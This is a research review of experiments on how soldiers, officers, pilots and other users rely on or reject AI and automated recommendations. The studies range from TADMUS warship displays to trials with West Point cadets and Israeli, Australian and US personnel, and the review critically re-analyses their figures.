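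Romeo and Conti report that trust in a system can also fall sharply after it fails, particularly the first time. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated this in 2015 by asking people to bet on either an algorithm or a human forecaster. Those who had first seen the algorithm make errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. Even a system that is right 90% of the time will produce some bad plans, so one bad plan is little evidence that a system is unreliable, though an officer who has lost soldiers to that plan may find this hard to accept.

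A commander who follows a bad plan usually learns of the mistake, but one who refuses a good plan rarely does, because nobody carries out the rejected plan. An officer who distrusts the software can therefore refuse sound advice for years without seeing any evidence of a mistake.

Not every refusal that ends badly is algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the *Vincennes* as an example, arguing that the crew rejected the ship's Aegis system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. But some of the crew had misread the airliner's climb as a descent, so they may not have considered the machine's answer and rejected it. Kahn and colleagues also note that people tend to blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, which may help explain why public debate about military AI pays more attention to over-reliance than to refusal.

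### Experiments with current AI

Recent work confirms that people follow wrong advice from AI systems as well as from older automation, but findings differ on how often. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. They add knowledge of AI and the demands of checking to the older list of causes. They also report that people who put more effort into checking accept fewer wrong recommendations. This is compatible with the labelling experiment, where people corrected less when correcting took more effort, because checking can work even if people do less of it as it becomes harder.

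Differences in participants may explain some of the disagreement between studies. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their jobs. On this evidence, an experienced staff planning a familiar kind of operation should be less prone to this bias than the public. The staff might lose that advantage on an unfamiliar problem, such as the electronic warfare planning given to an airman in the Air Force trial.

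Expertise did not protect the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
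|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With p = 0.7, as in the last 40 mammograms, the formula gives about 0.62 for the inexperienced readers and 0.71 for the very experienced ones. Accepting every suggestion without looking at the images would have given 0.70. The very experienced readers did barely better than that, and the inexperienced readers did worse because they both followed wrong suggestions and rejected right ones.

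These figures look far worse than the 7% in *Stuck on Suggestions*, partly because the radiologists' results on wrong advice count only the mammograms where the advice was wrong. The experiment's designers also created the suggestions themselves, making all the early ones correct and 30% of the later ones wrong. Real software might fail less often, or fail mainly on hard cases where a doctor is less likely to notice the error.

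Language models may add another cause, because they can argue fluently and confidently for a wrong answer, which the aid in the flight simulator could not. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians let a language model's wrong advice affect their diagnoses. The trial shows that people can still be misled when the advice comes from a language model, but it does not show that fluency makes the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluency plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Such a test would matter for a program like COA-GPT, which gives each plan a short account of why it should work. The account can help an officer find a false assumption, but it can also persuade the officer that somebody has already checked the assumptions.

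## How the display of a recommendation changes its use

What appears on the screen with a recommendation affects whether an officer can tell when it is wrong. The designer decides whether the software describes the situation or recommends an action, and whether it offers one option or several. The designer also decides whether to show the matching past case, reasons and a level of confidence, and whether the advice appears before or after the officer has formed a view.

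A new display can improve results just by making people accept more advice, as long as the system is usually right. To show that a display helps people tell good advice from bad, an experiment has to include both kinds and report the results for each separately.

### Describing the situation or naming an action

Display researchers distinguish command displays, which show the user what to do, such as "engage", from status displays, which show what is known, such as an aircraft's type, height and heading, and leave the user to choose what to do.

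*Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) compared the two kinds of display in a simulated air-defence task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Participants received status information about an aircraft's identity, a recommendation, or both. When the aid was reliable, each kind of help worked about equally well. When it made mistakes, people who had received recommendations did worse than those who had received only status information. Rovira and colleagues later found a similar difference at 80% reliability.

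A command display makes the user work backwards from the recommendation to the reasons for it. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison write in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that a captain told to engage an aircraft would want to go through the reasons before giving the order. If the screen does not show the reasons, the captain has to reconstruct them while the aircraft approaches.

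The result applies less directly to a plan for an operation. Once people know an aircraft is hostile, they may have nearly decided to engage it, but a brigade staff that knows the enemy's position still has to plan an attack. A program that generates courses of action must name actions at some point, but its designer can still show the facts each action depends on.

### The TADMUS prototype

The Navy's TADMUS programme mostly built status displays for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer. Here too, a "course of action" was only a ship's response to a single contact. For *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (1995), Rummel showed draft windows to 16 experienced officers before the first tests and asked how they would use them. Their answers, which include some sharp criticism, are opinions rather than measurements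 of performance.

The track profile showed the recent flight of one contact, including its altitude and distance from the ship, and both sides' weapon ranges. An officer could see at once whether an aircraft had climbed or descended, which the crew of the *Vincennes* had got wrong. One officer told Rummel that the meaning of a descent may depend on the aircraft's distance, which is a reason to plot height and distance on the same graph. Another pointed out that the way an aircraft flies does not show whether it can shoot. A commanding officer worried that the window would draw too much attention to one contact and away from the overall picture.

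The comparison with norms was the part of the prototype closest to a similarity measure. In the version most officers preferred, columns stood for types of aircraft, such as fighters or airliners, and rows for features, such as speed, altitude, radar emissions or place of origin. Coloured squares showed whether the contact's fit with the usual range was good, poor or uncertain. The display did not average the squares into a single score, so one serious mismatch stayed visible.

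The officers still found ways the matrix could mislead. Pilots do not always fly within the usual ranges, and a hostile pilot can imitate an airliner. A column of "fits" also looks more convincing than a column that is half "uncertain", though the aircraft could be either type. One officer called the matrix "more usable and more dangerous" than a simpler graph. Another had tried a similar matrix in training and found that "good guys could be shot" if people followed it blindly.

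A separate window held templates of typical behaviour. The officer chose an explanation for what a contact was doing, such as an attack, harassment or an aircraft in distress, and bars showed when each action was expected. White markers showed what the contact had done. If the attack template included a descent and the aircraft kept climbing, the missing marker would be a reason to doubt that it was attacking.

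Two of the 16 officers rated the template window very useful, ten useful and four useless. Several said that attack and harassment were hard to tell apart. One explained that an aircraft sent to harass might deliberately look dangerous, while a real attacker might hide its intentions for as long as possible. The window also showed the most likely explanation first, labelled "attack" in the example, and one officer wanted a less aggressive word because inexperienced trainees tended to go beyond the rules of engagement. The prototype tested with full teams did not include the window.

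The designers added a list of evidence to help with ambiguous contacts. In the draft that Rummel showed the officers, each explanation listed supporting evidence and assumptions but no evidence against it. The designers expected contrary evidence to rule an explanation out or to appear as support for another one. The later version, called the basis for assessment, showed the evidence for and against along with the assumptions. If the program rated an aircraft as a threat because it assumed the aircraft carried a weapon, the captain could send a friendly aircraft to look.

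The response manager combined a status display with a command display. It showed each planned response as a bar on a distance scale, running from the earliest to the latest point at which the action would work. A moving pointer marked the contact's position. For electronic jamming, for example, the bar named the action and the pointer showed why it was due now. Colours distinguished finished actions from those still to do. Hutchins and colleagues wanted the design to prevent omissions, the most common errors in their earlier tests, without giving officers a "checklist mentality".

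The reminder helps only if the list suits the contact. If the program classifies a civilian aircraft as a fighter, the response manager will remind the captain to do the wrong things.

### Trials of the prototype

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams in a simulated combat information centre. Each team played four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype added to the usual displays and two with the usual displays alone, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order and gave every team two practice scenarios, which makes the comparison fairer than if the unaided runs had always come first.

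The researchers stopped at set times to ask the teams which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, the teams named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. The difference was not significant late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious.

The prototype included a list of contacts ranked by priority, so part of the early gain may have come from reading that list. That help would still be useful, but it would disappear if the list ranked the contacts wrongly.

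Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take defensive actions in time. They were no more or less likely to issue warnings or to illuminate contacts with radar, both of which can provoke the other side. The researchers had predicted that better-informed teams would delay these actions. Some experts argued that captains might rightly avoid them against doubtful contacts, which would make the counts a poor measure of performance. Even if they are right, the null result is not evidence that the display helped.

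The teams exchanged less sensor information aloud with the prototype and had less need to clarify a contact's speed, altitude or identity. The share of their talk devoted to critical contacts and their questions about ambiguous orders both rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant. Morrison and colleagues noticed that officers referred to contacts more precisely with the prototype, and this may have encouraged the rest of the team to query a wrong number.

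Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the prototype in 66% of checks. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They mostly used the upper half of the screen, which showed the contact's data, its profile and the planned responses. The lower half showed the evidence for and against an assessment. Officers said this evidence helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it, so the part of the screen best suited to catching a wrong assessment was probably the hardest to use when a decision was urgent.

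The trial did not measure the windows separately, so nobody can say which one produced the gains. The comparison with norms was the least successful with users, who disliked it and did not use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

The officers became better at picking out important contacts. Morrison and colleagues give no separate results for contacts that the prototype misjudged, so the trial cannot show whether the officers also became better at rejecting a wrong assessment on the screen.

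The scoring adds some doubt. Experts judged the teams' tactical actions with a modified version of a standard performance index. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith later described agreement between raters on that index as a major challenge. They rewrote the index and improved the raters' training for the programme's last trial.

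That trial was to compare eight six-person teams using ordinary displays with eight that had both the prototype and extra training. The trained teams would replay scenarios on the prototype and discuss their decisions at the difficult moments. If they did better, the reason could be the display, the training or both together. Five other teams had used the prototype without the training in 1998, but mainly to refine the procedure. Four teams had completed the trial by June 1999.

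### Faster choices by experienced Marines

TADMUS was meant to help officers act sooner and better by giving them a display suited to recognition-primed decision making. *Decision-Making in a Dynamic Environment* (Kobus, Proctor and colleagues, 2000) is closer to a staff's work than the warship trials were, because it had 52 Marines choose a course of action for a battalion. They used a laptop that gave them a map, incoming reports and radio traffic. The battalion was moving towards an assembly area when reports placed the enemy where friendly troops were supposed to be.

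The researchers split the Marines at 90 days of command-post experience. The more experienced group took longer to assess the situation, 12.6 minutes on average against 7.7, but less time to choose a course of action, 3.1 minutes against 6.8. In the more experienced group, 87% chose the action that a book of tactical exercises recommended, compared with 48% of the less experienced group.

Kobus and colleagues conclude that displays that improve situational awareness will improve performance. Their experiment cannot show this because every participant used the same display. It shows a difference between participants, and their total time did not differ significantly with experience.

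The experienced Marines spent most of their time finding out what was happening. A program that puts a complete plan on the screen in the first minute could do harm by cutting into that time, though it might save them the shorter work of making a plan. The two groups were about equally confident in their plans, although one group's plans matched the book far more often. A commander's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to how much checking a recommendation needs.

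### One option or several

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied the effect of an early suggestion in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They had 30 airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather and think aloud as they worked. One version of the software let pilots sketch routes and then calculated the consequences. Another searched for a route that met the pilot's conditions. The most automated version proposed a route at the start.

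In one scenario the program proposed a poor route because it did not allow for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who saw this route at the start looked at fewer alternatives and were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to explore the problem themselves. The suggestion also influenced how the first group judged the weather.

The pilots could still sketch other routes, but a display with several options makes alternatives easier to consider. The options must differ in something important, however. Three river crossings at neighbouring sites, all hidden by smoke, would all fail if the enemy had drones with thermal cameras. The Swedish search program's grouped display handles this better, although nobody has tested whether it improves officers' choices.

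TADMUS offered several explanations of the situation instead of several actions. Choosing among explanations may be more useful early on, since an officer who has misread the situation will probably misjudge every plan offered.

### Reasons and confidence

Experiments on managing unmanned vehicles provide the best evidence that a display can improve judgement as well as acceptance. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with software that offered a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. They varied the software's "transparency", meaning how much it revealed about its plan. The lowest level showed the plan, the next added the reasons for it, and the highest added predicted results and their uncertainty.

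The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the software had not accounted for information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. With more transparency, people accepted the preferred plan more often when it was right and rejected it more often when it was wrong. Their workload and response times did not increase.

The task made this easier than it would be in a headquarters. The participants had the information the software missed, and a backup plan was ready when they rejected the first. Errors in three of eight missions also gave them good reason to stay alert. A staff that receives one bad plan in 50, with no sound backup, might benefit less from the same display.

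Displaying more information can also make people less critical of a recommendation. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a convoy using software that suggested route changes. Showing the software's reasons made people less likely to accept suggestions uncritically. Adding the age of the information behind those reasons increased uncritical acceptance again, apparently because people did not know how to interpret it. An officer may well need to know that a report is six hours old, but the display should also show what has probably changed since then.

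Explanations often fail to produce this improvement. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. In a 2025 review, Romeo and Conti warn that explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced users who know little about AI.

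The difference probably lies in whether the reader can check the explanation. An officer has nothing to test in "The southern route has lower risk", but an engineer can inspect the bridge if the explanation is "The southern route assumes that the bridge can carry 60 tonnes".

Confidence figures also need to be checked against outcomes. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator an aid for detecting ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more willing to reverse a response that was not working. The aid's confidence was a useful guide to when it was likely to be wrong. A planning program's confidence figure would help only if it were too, which is hard to check with so few comparable operations.

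### Showing the matched case

Showing the matched case could help an officer spot a bad analogy, since an officer who knows that a plan comes from Mogadishu can ask how the current city differs. But the story of a real operation that succeeded is also persuasive, and the success may draw attention away from those differences.

None of the TADMUS, flight-planning or unmanned-vehicle experiments gave officers the same plan with and without its matched case, so they provide no direct evidence of whether showing the case changes how officers use the plan. The comparison with norms and the template window came closest, but they used typical patterns rather than individual past events. Rummel's officers disagreed about them. One feared shooting friendly aircraft after a good-looking match, while another said that officers compared contacts with patterns anyway.

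Research outside the military gives some support for showing examples. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had people judge things like a person's income or occupation with help from an AI system. Some saw which features had influenced the AI's prediction, and others saw similar past examples. The feature explanations increased over-reliance, and people who saw examples made better decisions than those who saw features.

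Those tasks had known answers and many comparable examples. An officer may see only one past battle, chosen because it resembles the present one, with no record of what another plan would have achieved. This makes a poor comparison harder to notice.

A designer could reduce the risk by displaying the differences as prominently as the similarities, along with a similar operation that failed. This still would not reveal a condition missing from the records, such as the frozen marsh. Researchers could test the idea by giving officers identical recommendations with and without the past case, and making the case misleading in half the scenarios. If officers who saw the case accepted more sound plans and fewer unsound ones, it would have helped them judge. If they accepted more of both, the case would have persuaded them whether or not the plan was sound.

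### Advice before or after the officer's own judgement

A designer might hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded a view, since an early suggestion can narrow the search for alternatives. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach with people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, along with two others that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but people liked them less.

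People can misuse advice even after writing down their own answer first. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates before they saw the system's, yet they abandoned correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones. An officer who has committed to a plan in front of the staff may make the opposite error and defend it against better advice.

Forming a judgment before seeing the recommendation takes much longer for some tasks than for others. A captain can say in a few seconds whether an aircraft looks hostile, but a staff that had to write its own full plan first would lose most of the speed that the software was meant to provide. A smaller requirement might keep some of the benefit. Before opening the recommendation, the commander would write down what the plan must achieve and what could most easily ruin it, and the staff could then test the machine's plan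 on those points. No experiment described here has tried this with commanders. A trial would need to include sound plans as well as unsound ones, because a commander who writes down a fear may then find it in every plan.

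## Experiments with cadets and serving personnel

A commander judging a plan may respond to advice differently from a radiologist or a student using a joystick, so several research groups have run experiments on future officers and serving soldiers since 2023. Nearly all of them concern identifying or attacking a target, which is a much smaller decision than choosing a course of action for an operation.

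### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The two kinds differed in wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

In most rounds the cadet gave an answer, received advice, and then confirmed or changed the answer. In the remaining rounds the cadet received no advice. The screen attributed the advice to either an AI system or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

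The comparison group came from an earlier run of the same experiment. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 to test how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. It found that people who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, and that this levelled off among those who knew the most. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

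They then counted how often each group followed wrong AI advice and rejected correct AI advice. They used only the five easier rounds, in which all three features were visible enough to check the answer.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Right advice counted as rejected | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Wrong advice followed, adjusted share of wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |

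### What the percentages count

The rates in the second and fourth rows differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all. About 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 trials, close to the 516 in the table. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, close to 1,592. The 3.9% and 9.0% therefore appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, much as the 7% in *Stuck on Suggestions* was a share of all assessments.

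Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. The better estimate of the cadets' rate is 8.3% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the public. These figures come from a regression restricted to wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and beliefs about it. The unadjusted rates are similar if half the advice was wrong. On that assumption, the cadets followed 20 of about 258 wrong recommendations (7.8%), and the public followed 143 of about 796 (18%).

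The figure of 44% to 45% for "algorithm aversion" is harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Advice that is right at random half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, however accurate those answers are, so this filter would have left about 260 cadet trials, not 516.

If the AI's advice was correct in about 258 trials, 229 rejections would mean that the cadets rejected 89% of the correct advice. That is hard to believe of people who had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The count of rejections therefore probably includes trials in which a cadet answered correctly, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the same answer.

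If the cadets' first answers were also right 77% of the time in the easier rounds, right advice would have agreed with about 199 of them and contradicted about 59. The cadets changed their answer in about 29 of the trials with right advice, so by this rough estimate they kept a wrong answer despite right advice about 30 times. That is half of the times they needed correcting, but only 6% of all the trials.

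By the same reasoning, wrong advice contradicted about 199 correct first answers, and the cadets switched to the wrong answer in 20 of these cases, or 10%. Accepting half of the useful corrections and a tenth of the misleading ones would show fairly good judgement, and would be better evidence of it than anything in the table. But this calculation assumes that first answers were as accurate as those in practice. It does not work for the public, who scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing. With that score, the calculation would imply that they followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, so their first answers had probably improved since practice.

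Kahn and colleagues also conclude that people in both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. The data do not support that conclusion if the responses counted as rejections include some in which people agreed with the advice. This problem does not affect the comparison of cadets with the public on wrong advice.

### Responding to claims about testing

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was described as an AI system or a human made almost no difference. Neither description affected how often the young members of the public changed their answers. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of justified confidence, since a tested system should deserve more trust than an untested one.

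In this experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so the sensible rule the cadets applied did not help them.

The cadets also changed their answers less often overall, 6.5% of the time against 11.6% for the public. The paper's table of averages gives higher rates, 14% and 23%, but the cadets' rate is still the lower one. Some of the cadets' resistance to wrong advice may therefore be a general reluctance to change their minds. That reluctance would have done them little harm here, because someone who is right 77% of the time can safely ignore an adviser who is right half the time.

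### Whether training made the difference

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* credits the cadets' education. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of it. But the teaching was not randomly assigned, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it was the cause.

The cadets and the public also differed in many other ways. Of the cadets, 72% were male, compared with 43% of the public. All the cadets attended one selective American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets were much better at the task, and someone who can recognise the aircraft needs advice less. The regression controls for practice scores, but a score from five aircraft is a crude measure of skill. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and they earned a small amount of course credit.

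The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the aircraft task had not changed and the average person still knew little about AI in 2025. The task was the same, but chatbots came into wide use between the surveys, and by 2025 many people had seen an AI system give a confident wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores must reflect this wider exposure. Young civilians surveyed in 2025 might also have been more suspicious of AI.

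The study's regression gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets from wrong advice. Among people who received wrong advice, neither background in AI nor beliefs about it predicted who followed the advice. Something else about being a cadet may have mattered, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, or the measure of AI background may have been too rough to detect an effect.

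A survey of American civilian students in the same year would remove the differences in date and country. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would come closer to isolating the effect of the academy's teaching, and giving the AI course to a random half of a class would isolate it better. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", so even a proven effect would be weak evidence about units without such training.

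### Israeli personnel approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, describes the largest of these studies, two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close copy of a real AI system that recommends targets and used it to study decisions about strikes, which carry much higher stakes.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes the main results of this study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was larger when the strike would cause a great deal of collateral damage. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's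 *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, is more cautious about this last result. It says that explanations "reduced" the aversion to the software and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

Neither account gives the size of these effects. The gap could be two percentage points or 20, and which of these it is would matter to an army. A study with more than 2,000 participants can detect differences too small to change many decisions.

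Shereshevsky reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias. The result is good evidence against the idea that people trust a recommendation more because a machine made it. That idea is the simplest version of a common assumption among legal scholars, that officers will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. Participants approved fewer strikes recommended by the software than by human officers, but they may still have approved too many from both. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the strikes recommended by each source were sound, and that participants approved 70% of the officers' recommendations and 60% of the software's. They would be more sceptical of the software but would still approve some unsound strikes on its advice.

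The "algorithm aversion" in this study may not have been a mistake. If the software made more errors than the intelligence officers did, participants were right to approve fewer of its strikes.

The effect of detailed information is also ambiguous, because the difference could disappear if participants approved more strikes from the software or fewer from the officers. As in the civilian experiments on explanations, more approvals would be an improvement only if the additional strikes were sound.

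Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The participants' approvals killed no one, and no commander was waiting for the next target, so the result does not establish how Israeli officers used such systems in Gaza. It does give reason not to assume that soldiers always defer to a machine.

### Australian trainee officers with labelled video

An Australian experiment displayed the advice on the scene itself, rather than after a first answer as in West Point's experiment. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each participant acted as the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In every clip a stranger appeared, and the participant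 could shoot by clicking the mouse or let the clip run to its end. The orders allowed participants to shoot only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

The researchers varied what the stranger carried, such as a rifle or a camera, and in some clips the stranger's clothing or sex. Some clips had no labels on the screen, some had correct labels of the kind that object-recognition software produces, and some had incorrect ones. In three of the four sets of results, what the stranger carried had a large effect on whether participants decided correctly. The labels had no statistically significant effect in any of them.

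Optimists about military AI expect such tools to prevent mistakes, and pessimists expect soldiers to stop thinking for themselves. Dobos and colleagues point out that both assume soldiers will take notice of the tools, but these participants may have ignored them.

However, a result that is not statistically significant is weak evidence of no effect when the sample is small. The 81 participants made about 970 decisions, which the analysis divided by type of clip and picture quality. In the most precise set of results, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, with a standard error of 0.21. If the figures are log-odds, as is usual for this kind of model, participants decided correctly about 70% of the time on average, and the 95% confidence interval for clips with correct labels would run from about 61% to 78%. So correct labels might have prevented a quarter of the mistakes without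 the study detecting it.

In the other type of clip, participants were right about 95% of the time, so correct labels could hardly improve their accuracy. Wrong labels could still have reduced it, but participants made so few mistakes that the estimates are imprecise.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the Australian trainees trusted what they could see for themselves, and may have ignored the labels because they had been told the labels could be wrong. The warning cannot be the whole explanation, because the students in the flight-simulator experiment followed most wrong instructions despite a similar warning. Unlike those students, the trainees had the evidence and the label in the same picture, and the label only named an object without telling them to shoot.

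Participants often made the wrong decision even when they could see the scene. Read as log-odds, the results for the sharper pictures imply that they were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera, so they shot most of the people with cameras. A correct label might have been most useful in the camera clips. The published model estimates one average effect of labels for each set, so a benefit limited to these clips might not have shown up.

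The Australian result suggests that people may disregard a machine when they have direct evidence of their own, even if they misread that evidence. A commander reading a plan usually has no such evidence, so the result gives little reason to expect the same independence from commanders.

### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most of them were between 36 and 55 years old, and they were more senior than cadets, who will not command an operation for many years. He used a conjoint experiment, a survey that describes an imaginary product or policy and randomly changes several of its features at once to measure how much each one matters on average.

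Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology used by the US Army in a large war. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose and precision, who regulated it, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died. After each one, the officer rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Officers' average trust in AI was 0.59 when its precision was moderate, 0.62 when it was substantial and 0.70 when it was maximum. The difference between the lowest and highest averages is a little under half a point on the original scale. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control and when international rules applied.

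Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that military personnel uncritically defer to machines. The results show that officers say they want precise, supervised systems, but they don't show whether officers would defer to one, because no machine gave them advice. Stated views may not predict behaviour. The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message also knew the right rule when asked in a questionnaire afterwards.

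The survey also gave officers information that a commander rarely has. Officers might read, for example, that the technology had maximum precision and contributed greatly to the mission. A commander has to judge a recommendation before finding out whether it works, and "precision" has no agreed meaning for a plan. Officers answered a question about a new technology in the field, but Lushenko presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions. He thinks officers probably use similar standards at every level of war, which is reasonable, but this survey cannot test it.

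### Choosing a convoy route

An experiment called *Leading the Convoy* comes closer to a choice among courses of action. It compared 29 special operations personnel (average age 38) with 126 undergraduates (average age 19). In a computer simulation, participants chose the best route for a convoy. An automated tool recommended one route, a human aid recommended another, and a third had no recommendation. The researchers took each choice as a sign of whether the participant relied on the tool, the human or their own reasoning. Participants also rated the risk and their workload.

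This setup has an advantage over the target experiments because it makes people choose between conflicting recommendations, as a commander must when the software favours one plan and the operations officer another. Participants can also reject both and still act.

Choice of route is an imperfect measure of reliance, though, because participants who work through the information independently and arrive at the tool's route are counted as relying on it. Asking participants to choose a route before they saw any recommendation would separate independent agreement from reliance. The groups also differed in age by an average of 19 years, so any difference in their results could come from age as easily as from military experience.

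A route is also only one part of a plan. The convoy leader does not have to decide which forces to send, what they should do on arrival or how to respond if the enemy moves. The Marines in Kobus and colleagues' experiment chose a course of action without a machine's recommendation. The published reports of the Air Force trials do not show how often people accepted sound recommendations and rejected unsound ones.

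### Why the results differ

The target experiments and the survey of senior officers seem to disagree about whether soldiers trust AI too much or too little. Much of the disagreement arises because they measured different things.

| Study | Decision | Evidence the participant could check | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Three visible features | Changes of answer after advice |
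| *Black Box Warfare* | Approve a strike or not | Intelligence about the target | Approval by source of the information |
| Dobos and colleagues | Shoot or not | The stranger on video | Correct decisions with and without labels |
| Lushenko | None | None | Stated trust |

The four results are consistent with each other. The same officer could follow wrong advice about an aircraft one time in 12, approve fewer strikes proposed by software than by colleagues, ignore a label on a person she can see, and say that she trusts precise systems. Even together, the results don't show whether she would accept a bad plan for an operation such as a river crossing.

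The effect of stakes also depends on the consequences of refusing a recommendation. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow the software when civilians were in danger. Refusing a strike usually leaves the target alive and the civilians unharmed, at least for the moment, so refusal can seem safer in doubtful cases. But a commander who refuses a course of action still needs another one, which may be more dangerous. High stakes might therefore make a commander more cautious about the machine without making the final decision safer.

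The ability to verify probably matters most for a commander's plan. Kahn and colleagues left the five harder rounds out of their count of errors because one of the three features was completely hidden, so the cadets could not tell whether the advice was right. The low rate of 8.3% therefore comes entirely from rounds in which they could check the advice. Excluding the harder rounds made sense for measuring automation bias, since following advice that nobody can check is not clearly a mistake. But a commander with a plan from a machine often cannot check it either, like the cadets in those rounds.

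The cadets also answered before they received any advice. A program that generates courses of action usually shows its plan to a commander who has not yet made one, so the commander may have no first answer to defend. Seeing a plan early may also narrow the commander's search for alternatives, as in the flight-planning experiment. Commanders in a headquarters could therefore follow advice more often than the West Point cadets did, although they have hours to think instead of ten seconds and can ask their staff for a second opinion.

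A commander who cannot check the plan may rely instead on what others say about the system. The cadets responded to such claims, as did the wider public sample in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. How useful it is to rely on these claims depends on whether the system was tested on similar problems, and few staffs would have the records to find out.

### Why nobody has run the direct test

In the missing experiment, officers would receive complete plans from a machine, some sound and some with a serious flaw that takes work to find. Half the officers would sketch their own plan before seeing the machine's. The researchers would count how often each group ended up with a workable plan, whether the machine's or their own.

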